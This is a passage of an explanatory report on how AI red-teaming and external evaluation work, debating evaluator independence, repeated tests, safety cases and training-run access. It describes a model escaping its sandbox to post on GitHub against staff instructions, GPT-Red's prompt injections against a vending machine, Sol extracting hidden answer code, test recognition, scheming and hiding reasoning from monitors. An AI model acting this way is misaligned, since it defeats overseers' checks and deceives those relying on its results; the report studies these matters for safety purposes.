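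The commercial reason applies to some faults more than others. A bank that buys a chatbot will soon notice if it insults account holders, but may never notice, or lose money from, a weakness that lets a stranger use the same model to attack a power company. A developer that sincerely followed its customers' wishes could therefore test well for the first fault and badly for the second, leaving the public with less protection than it had been led to expect.

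### The case against evaluators

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, go much further. They want funders and staff to leave evaluation altogether, including at third-party evaluators such as Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and to press for laws instead.

The campaigners argue that evaluation depends on rules that do not exist. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The finding protects people only if somebody then has to keep the model off the market. If no law requires this, the company may ignore the finding. They also say that evaluation attracts money and talented people who might otherwise have helped to get such a law passed.

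As an unqualified statement about the law, this is wrong. The EU's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing, as *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, notes. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Defenders of evaluation add that a law against releasing models with dangerous abilities is hard to pass, and harder to enforce, if nobody knows how to measure those abilities. If evaluators already exist, they argue, the law only has to make developers work with them.

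That is a good reply about enforcement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a duty to test and disclose is weaker than a duty to hold back a model that fails. Whether evaluation crowds out campaigning is harder to judge. Both sides have mostly offered impressions, and the answer depends on what the same people would have done otherwise and how much evaluators' results helped the existing laws to pass.

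The campaigners also object to where evaluation places the burden of proof. An evaluator usually asks whether a model is dangerous, and the company goes ahead if nobody can show that it is. The campaigners think companies should instead have to prove that their research will not kill everyone, because leading researchers have named the technology as a possible cause of human extinction. Red-teaming could not prove this, because it cannot rule out undiscovered weaknesses.

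In the United States and Britain, companies may generally sell anything the law does not forbid, so anyone who wants a restriction already has to argue for it. Evaluators did not create that burden. American drug makers once worked under the same presumption, but since 1962 they have had to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress imposed that requirement only after a public outcry, and built it on decades of weaker rules. Defenders of evaluation hope to lay similar groundwork for AI more quickly.

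Evaluators could still help to keep the burden of proof off developers. A minister who reads that outside experts tested a model and found nothing alarming may feel less need to demand proof that it is safe. Researchers could in principle check whether evaluations have this effect by studying how officials use the reports.

Finally, the campaigners argue that outside evaluators are not independent. Developers decide who may test a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Many senior evaluators used to work for developers, and others may hope to do so. Even without pressure, people who share a training, a social circle and a job market will tend to overlook the same failures because they worry about the same things.

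Defenders answer that expertise is scarce. Financial regulators also recruit from finance, because few others understand it. Defenders would rather judge evaluators by their conduct than by their former colleagues or housemates. By that standard, the UK institute's finding about Astra's attacks on outside software projects counts in the evaluators' favour, because it reflected badly on OpenAI. But conduct reveals little about shared blind spots, because nobody records a fault that everyone misses.

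### A narrower idea of a fault

A red team tends to find the kinds of fault it looks for, even if it has unlimited access and complete independence. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI companies have reduced red-teaming from questioning plans to finding flaws in models. After Israeli analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. The US Army later ran a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge their own side's planning. Critics of this kind can challenge a plan before anyone carries it out, whereas many AI companies, according to Majumdar and colleagues, test something they have already built.

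If a hospital commissioned a chatbot to advise patients who had just gone home after surgery, testers of the model would try to make it recommend a fatal dose of painkillers. The chatbot could pass every such test and still harm patients because the hospital had closed the phone line to its nurses. Majumdar and colleagues want critics to start when the chatbot is only an idea, by asking whether the hospital needs AI for this at all, what motivates the project, and what the system must never do. The critics would then return at every later stage, including when the hospital retires the system and has to dispose of the patients' records.

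Some practitioners also think the practice has changed. Singh and colleagues, who work at the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. One interviewee, whom they call Will, thought much of what now passes for red-teaming was ordinary checking that companies should have done before release. "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered," he said. Another, Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, saw red-teaming as making up for the lack of good evaluations of these models. Her team did it only for major releases because repeating it for every small change would have cost too much. The two opinions are compatible, since a red team that has to do quality control has less time to look for problems nobody has considered.

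Testing before release also misses problems that depend on how people use a product. David, an expert in auditing algorithms, pointed out to Singh and colleagues that someone trying to break a product uses it differently from someone going about daily life. A tester may discover that an image generator draws every nurse as a white woman. How much that matters depends partly on how many people ask for pictures of nurses, which the company learns only after release.

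At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. Her question exposed a gap that few professional testers would have thought to look for. But Singh and colleagues stress that the public could only judge systems that companies had already built. The student, for example, had no say in the model's training data.

Red-teaming also requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Gillespie and colleagues compare it with the early years of content moderation, when social media companies were deciding which posts to remove. The companies relied on their own engineers, who worked largely by instinct and often underestimated harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. AI companies likewise began red-teaming while their staff were still working out which harms to look for. Gillespie and colleagues fear the same mistakes will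 follow if these judgements stay inside the companies, where outsiders cannot challenge them.

The critics disagree about what companies leave out. Weedon complained that OpenAI's contest favoured faults such as deception and the misuse of tools over child abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She worried that hypothetical attackers were drawing attention away from people already suffering harm. Gillespie and colleagues similarly think that many red teams spend too much effort on "ungrounded, existential risks". The campaigners for a ban complain instead that evaluators hardly mention extinction. Feffer and colleagues counted 69 papers on harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and only 19 on harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. They wanted more work on the second kind.

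This disagreement weakens the claim that companies have narrowed red-teaming in one convenient direction. It also shows how much depends on the choice of target, which the company usually makes. Events can change which targets look sensible. Attacks by AI agents on other people's computers might have seemed a distant concern in August 2025, but much less so after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

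A narrow test can still be demanding. When OpenAI's experts had Astra break into a web browser, they learned something definite and alarming about the model. The test's narrowness helped because everyone could agree on whether the attack had worked. Asking whether society was ready for Astra would probably have produced thoughtful opinions but no result that obliged anyone to act. Even so, a demanding test of the model cannot replace that wider question.

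Majumdar and colleagues admit that their wider version would be difficult to carry out. Departments would have to work together in new ways and use tools that do not yet exist, and methods from computer security may not suit systems as unpredictable as AI models. They do not report a trial of their framework, so it is not known whether questioning the plan would have prevented more harm than testing the model. Singh and colleagues add that a critic who knows too little about an organisation does not know where to look, while one who knows it very well may become complacent. Sending in more outsiders addresses only the complacency.

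### Who does the testing, and on what terms

Pay, time and job security limit what a red team finds, as does the choice of targets. Gillespie and colleagues describe a workforce of employees, invited experts, contract workers and volunteers. Employees usually have secure jobs and understand the technology, but they may not be able to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies have sometimes rewarded outside experts with prestige, free use of a model or the prospect of a job instead of money. More than 2,000 volunteers took part in red-teaming at DEF CON. To test its early models, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained people through crowdwork platforms, which offer small online tasks for pay, and told them to make the models behave badly.

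Such arrangements affect the findings. In the crowd exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Singh and colleagues report that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used a template, asking for an insulting term that began with a certain letter and referred to a certain group, then changing the letter or the group and asking again. This was a sensible way to earn a living from badly paid tasks, but it produced many similar attacks and few discoveries, even though a company could still report an impressive total number of attacks.

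Better-placed testers may hold things back for a different reason. Singh and colleagues found that experts working under confidentiality agreements often chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, because once they had reported it, speaking or writing about it later might breach the agreement.

The work can also hurt the people who do it. A red-teamer may have to spend the day thinking like a child abuser or a racist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress people feel when they act against their moral code, even for a good purpose. They acknowledge that little research exists on red-teamers themselves. Much of their evidence concerns content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. But one study of several kinds of worker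 found that red-teamers faced similar psychological difficulties.

Organisers have tried warnings, breaks, the right to decline a topic, and counselling. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that low use of these services shows there is little need for them. The DEF CON organisers took it as a good sign that nobody had visited the therapists on call, but people may stay away because of stigma or because they do not recognise that they need help. Contract workers may also fear for their jobs or be unable to spare the time.

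Automation could spare people some of this, as OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra presumably did. Gillespie and colleagues expect people will still have to make many of the judgements about what counts as harm. They worry that companies will spend less on looking after those people once most attacks are automated.

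## The view that routine makes adversarial testing stronger

Several of the critics' complaints apply more to occasional testing than to permanent programmes. Volunteers who test a model for an hour cannot learn much about it, and a company that brings in testers once can easily neglect to do so again. Developers and professional red teams present regular testing as the remedy. They argue that a permanent team gains skill and access, and that its findings accumulate. They also think a company will find it harder to skip a scheduled test or to dispute a limit it set in advance. Most of the support for this view comes from the developers' own papers and announcements, which are better evidence of what the developers do than of how well it works.

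### What a permanent team learns

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. The team starts with a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. It has learned that elaborate mathematical attacks are seldom necessary, because simple tricks often work just as well on a real product. The most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in several parts of a system.

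In one operation the team examined a service that used AI to process videos and found an outdated piece of ordinary video software, through which an attacker might have reached internal systems. Testers who only typed requests to the model would have missed it. The service's developers updated the software and cut it off from the network.

A team also learns from experience which attacks to skip. Small models, unlike large ones, often cannot read instructions in unusual encodings, so trying such an attack on them is probably a waste of time. To test more widely, Microsoft's red team wrote PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates attacks, varies them and scores the responses. The toolkit can also repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works, which is useful because a model may answer the same request differently each time.

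Microsoft's red team only looks for risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. The testers therefore never have to judge their own fixes, but they depend on the product teams to act. Five case studies chosen by the red team cannot show how often the product teams did so.

### Choosing the testers and the model

OpenAI identifies what could go wrong before deciding which testers to recruit. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis that names the risk, the people it would affect, and who or what would cause it. For the image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave more weight to misinformation and bias than to the scientific knowledge it had tested in GPT-4, so it needed different testers. OpenAI's own staff usually choose the first targets because they have seen the early results. The company therefore still sets the starting point, as Gillespie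 and colleagues feared, but outside testers can then narrow or widen the list.

The version tested also matters. One without safeguards is awkward to use, and the company may have to build it specially. With some safeguards in place, testers can test the model's refusals, and with all of them they can test the surrounding filters too. Only the released product includes everything, such as the enforcement of usage rules, and by then customers are already using it. A company that tests throughout development can use each version in turn, instead of having to choose one as it would if it tested only once.

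Regular dealings with outside laboratories have also led developers to give them deeper access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving models with and without safeguards to specialists in biology and computer security. Several organisations could also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability.

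Sometimes outsiders check the method instead of the model. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Few outside laboratories could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to spend several weeks reviewing its procedure. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations. It recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest, so readers can see where the company and the assessors still disagreed.

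### From a finding to a repeatable test

Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of work, and the finding can easily be forgotten. OpenAI turns some findings into tests that it can run on every later model. The tester records the request, the model's response, the type of harm and its severity. Staff then check whether the response breaks a policy, and may write a new policy if none applies. They have a model generate many variants of the tester's requests, and another program checks whether new models respond as the policy requires.

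Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3 after testers found gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. Testers of GPT-4 noticed that it could read and write encoded text, and OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could disguise a message so that another could recover it.

Repetition also makes changes visible. In August 2025, researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI published a test of whether twelve models would try to persuade people of harmful positions, and they later repeated it on newer models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time on plainly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly ever refused. Testing Gemini 3 Pro alone would have shown that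 it did badly, but not that it did worse than its predecessor.

### Limits fixed in advance

Once a company has published a result for every model, a missing result in the next system card is easy to notice. This is the simplest argument for routine, but it works only if somebody outside the company looks for the missing result and asks about it. Meyer and Rowan would not expect that to happen.

A company that wants to launch a product can nearly always find a reason why a particular risk is acceptable. Thresholds set in advance are meant to make this harder. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A manager who wants to release a High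 model without safeguards has to either change a published rule or claim that the model is not High, which colleagues can check against the test results.

OpenAI treats alarms in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators examine suspicious activity by models that use tools. If they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

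Developers can still relax such limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. It also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at the company, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Routine may make a missing test easy to notice, but a report can look the same whether a test took days or weeks.

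### Safety cases

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making training itself safer. They apply to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they do not cover internal use or release. OpenAI presented the guidelines as a step towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

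Under an ordinary release gate, a company can proceed if its testers find nothing serious. A safety case requires the company to argue that proceeding is safe, and the tests supply only part of the evidence. Suppose a company claims that a model cannot reach the internet during training. It might break this into three smaller claims: the network has no open route to the outside, the model cannot get round the barriers, and monitors would stop it if it did. Red-teamers would then attack each claim. If they found a way out to the internet, the argument would fail, and training would have to wait until the company fixed the problem. This moves the burden of proof part of the way towards where the campaigners for a ban want it, although the developer still writes and approves the argument.

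OpenAI's guidelines recommend attacking the training systems with checkpoints from the current run, because an older model might miss an escape route that a newer one would find. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents did and setting thresholds for test recognition that would block a model from advancing. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but did not know whether it would be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

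A recent case gives this view some support. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use.

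This was a demanding test, and its results changed the system. But OpenAI's own tests had evidently missed vulnerabilities before. On 22 October two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new ones in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

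### How a repeated test wears out

The main technical objection to routine testing is that a test loses value as a company repeats it. Developers use the failures they find to train the next model, which then does better on the same test. Its resistance to new attacks may improve much less.

The invented figures below show how this can happen. A company runs the same suite of 200 attacks on three successive versions of a model. For each version, it also hires new testers, who write 200 attacks that nobody has used in training.

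| Version of the model | Successful attacks from the old suite | Successful new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Second, after training on the old suite | 4 of 200 (2%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Third | 0 of 200 (0%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The second version was only a quarter less vulnerable to new attacks than the first, although results from the old suite alone made it look 20 times as resistant. That improvement came from the part of the training that carried over to new attacks. The third version was more vulnerable to new attacks than the second, yet it scored perfectly on the old suite. This can happen without anyone cheating. The company repaired every fault it knew about, as its critics would want.

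OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) contains real examples of the pattern. It describes a model trained to attack other models with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material a model reads while doing a job, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and finishing their work. As those models improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. In one trial, it practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

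OpenAI built GPT-Red partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. It compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training, using an older model, GPT-5.1, as the target. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. A company that relied on the human result would have thought the model much safer than it was.

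The same work shows that training with GPT-Red can make a model more resistant to attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help. Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no sign that it had achieved this by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI measured resistance to GPT-Red in settings it had kept out of training, but Sol had still been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker that uses different methods. OpenAI also reports that it kept finding new threats to existing models as it expanded the training.

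Some tests are too narrow from the start. Many safety scores come from single requests, although a real attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The two methods also ranked the models differently, so Conley and Chang (2026) warned in *Proprietary Problems* that single-prompt scores alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on. Their comparison suggests that a company could repeat single-prompt tests for years and learn little about how its models would handle a persistent attacker.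 The comparison does not show that the tests had worn out, since both kinds were run at about the same time.

Anthropic made a similar criticism in a research paper of 13 November 2026. Kumari describes one of the paper's examples in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*: a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to exploit someone. Anthropic also objected to scoring models by how often they refuse. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent score but fail people who needed a sympathetic answer. If test questions end up in the training data, a model can also pass by recognising them.

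A test can also go out of date because models change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff gave it a public programming challenge and told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's own instructions called for posting on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then posted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met this barrier, so they had stayed within it partly because they lacked persistence. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of failure.

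### Models that recognise a test

Even a new test may not reveal how a model normally behaves if the model notices it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Apollo later reported a much higher figure for Astra, but it came from different tests, so the numbers do not form a trend. They still show that awareness can grow during training and is now common in at least some conditions.

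A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result, because the model may behave well if it expects someone to be watching, or badly if it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic saw the second when it ran a simulation of an earlier security incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Before every harmful action, they had stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated. In a real network, they might have refrained, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too. Anthropic was cautious about drawing conclusions either way.

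Models can also exploit the test itself. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It gave the model a set of software tasks and counted it as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

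The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

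METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An established test run by experienced people had therefore settled very little by itself, and METR had to rely partly on information from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication.

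METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore harder to interpret after many rounds of testing and repair than at the beginning.

### Keeping the tests useful

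One reply to the objection is to replace the tests. Anthropic says its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute has improved and expanded a set of simulations that it first reported on in November 2025. The simulations, described in the institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, place a model in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and examine whether it would sabotage safety research.

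New tests make it harder to compare a model with its predecessors, but a company can keep using the old ones too. In the invented example, the 200 original attacks no longer measure how safe the model is. They could still show that a later version had lost an old protection, much as FAR.AI's repeated test showed the decline in Gemini. The company would use new attacks to estimate the remaining weakness and would have to publish both results to avoid misleading anyone.

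Professional red teams also distinguish their work from fixed test suites. At Microsoft, other teams run the standard safety datasets, while the red team looks for harms they do not cover. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the red team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving their sex. The team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. It has also studied how chatbots respond to users in distress, and is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the answers, without which an automated judge would be of little use.

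Such open-ended testing is hard to scale up. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and that smaller organisations may be unable to afford this testing on a large scale. Anthropic's November paper proposes a compromise in which one AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so each conversation can develop differently. A second model can then grade the result, although Anthropic warns that automated judges may miss harmful information or favour models from their own developer.

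Developers can also test during training and early internal use, when failures are easier to fix. After its long-running model got out of the sandbox and caused other trouble, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. If that is right, it counts against the charge of means–ends decoupling, because the test results were connected to what happened afterwards. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which published it only several weeks after restoring access.

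Frequent testing during training could make the problem worse if developers trained the model on every result. They have to keep some tests, and some signs of misconduct, out of training. OpenAI's September guidelines, for example, recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that reward it, so that it does not learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while misbehaving. METR regarded this restraint as one of OpenAI's better safety practices, but warned that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a model has become safer or has only learned to evade the monitors. Checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

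## The view that testers need a footing outside the firm

Only the developer can give outsiders deep access to its models, and it can later withdraw that access. Some people see this as the main weakness of outside testing. They argue that testers will keep pressing unwelcome findings only if they do not depend on the developer for their access, income or right to speak.

A small testing firm might earn half its income from one AI company and find a serious flaw in that company's new model a week before release. Even if nobody tells the testers to keep quiet, they may describe the flaw as moderate, or spend less time the following year on the kind of test that exposed it. If they report it bluntly and the company ignores them, a confidentiality agreement may stop them from telling anyone else.

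A tester who is free to publish has another way to draw attention to a finding. OpenAI, for example, made ChatGPT's training data harder to extract only after the researchers who found the flaw published their paper. This is one case, and OpenAI may have been working on a repair before then.

### Five kinds of independence

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* places evaluations on a spectrum with grey areas throughout. In-house testing is "first-party", contracted testing is "second-party", and only research by people with no contract with the developer is "third-party". Companies and evaluators use "third-party" more loosely, including for testers who have an agreement with the developer.

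Testers can be independent of the firm in one respect and dependent on it in another, so a single spectrum can't fully describe their independence. It matters who employs them, who pays for the work, who controls access, who chooses the questions and who can stop publication.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to models. In October 2026, three of its staff reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had worked only from the company's own report, and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They expected different terms in future. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers knew about the veto while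 writing.

| Tester | Employer | Who pays | Who controls access | Who chooses the questions | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own red-teamer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, reviewing Anthropic's report | METR | METR | Anthropic | METR, within the limits of the report | Anthropic |
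| A university researcher with an ordinary account | The university | The university or a funder | The developer, through its terms of service | The researcher | Nobody at the developer |
| METR, testing a DeepSeek model | METR | METR | Nobody, as anyone can download the model | METR | Nobody at DeepSeek |

METR lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Anyone can download these, so METR needed no permission to test them, but it could examine only the finished models.

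An evaluator can accidentally lose control over the questions if the developer sees the test and trains its next model on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep secrets from developers as well as the other way round.

### Protecting people who test without permission

Researchers who have no agreement with a company can publish what they like, but the company's rules may forbid the research itself. In a 2024 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others noted that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies often prohibited research into their models' flaws. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, and American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks added to the risk. OpenAI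 had already alleged that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, as part of its effort to have the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed. Such rules mainly deter people who would report what they found, because criminals ignore terms of service.

The proposed remedy was a voluntary safe harbour with a legal and a technical part. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities (the legal part), and not to close the researchers' accounts (the technical part). Both promises would cover any output that the company's own rules prohibited. Most existing protections covered only traditional security problems, such as break-ins to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

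OpenAI extended its protections to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Wider adoption seems to have been slow. In 2025, Longpre and Appel were still asking companies for a safe harbour and wrote that independent evaluation lacked legal protection.

Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that anyone reads a tester's finding. Suppose a student discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to anyone who claims to coach a gymnastics team. Other companies' models may well have the same flaw, but she tells only one company, through a general email address, and hears nothing. Longpre and Appel summarise a plan by 34 authors for handling such reports. She would fill in a standard form describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and, ideally, how often it occurs. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the form to every company affected and, after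 a delay, to the public. The plan also calls for companies to pay rewards for such reports. The centre would help a finding reach someone able to act on it, and the prospect of publication would put some pressure on that person, but the centre could not order a repair.

### Paying for assessments

Evaluators who have a developer's cooperation still need money for staff and computing. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn against letting each company pay its own assessor. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

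They propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and those who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Under this plan, a company that disliked an assessor could not cut off its fee, but the companies could still let the whole fund shrink unless they were required to contribute.

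In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie want a profession of independent auditors, with written standards, official accreditation, and lower insurance premiums for companies that submit to credible checks. Their model is TÜV, the German inspection system, which grew out of an association that businessmen founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. They point out that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault.

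Nobody can yet inspect an AI model with the same confidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot examine.

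### The argument for testing during training

New funding alone would not show outsiders how a company trains its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that outside evaluators have usually arrived too late. Until recently, they often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, when the company may already have used the model internally for months. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and questioning the model will not reveal those.

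Evaluation awareness is another reason to look inside, and Apollo Research (2026) had already cited it in May when asking for deeper access.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) applies the argument to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. Testers can catch a scheming model if it misbehaves where they can see it or reasons in a way they can understand. A model that does neither will pass, but it may have done one or the other earlier in training, so an earlier checkpoint might reveal a tendency that the final one conceals.

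Apollo suggests testing those earlier checkpoints first, then moving on to the training data and then to the developer's own decisions. Those decisions matter because a series of sensible repairs can hide a problem. If a company notices alarming passages in a model's private reasoning, it might add examples of more acceptable reasoning to the training data. After enough rounds of this, the company may have taught the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without intending to.

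Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also concedes that nobody knows how to test for a scheming model, even with perfect access, because no one has yet seen one emerge in ordinary use. Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them.

Whether outsiders should do this work is debatable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says third-party assessments can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. Apollo accepts that developers know more about their own training, but expects them to look mainly for faults that harm the product, which competent scheming may not do. Apollo adds that outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's account of its secret training data. An independent evaluator could inspect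 the data and report only a conclusion. This would protect the company's secrets, but the public would have to take the evaluator's word for it, which is close to what Cotra objects to.

### The pledges of September 2026

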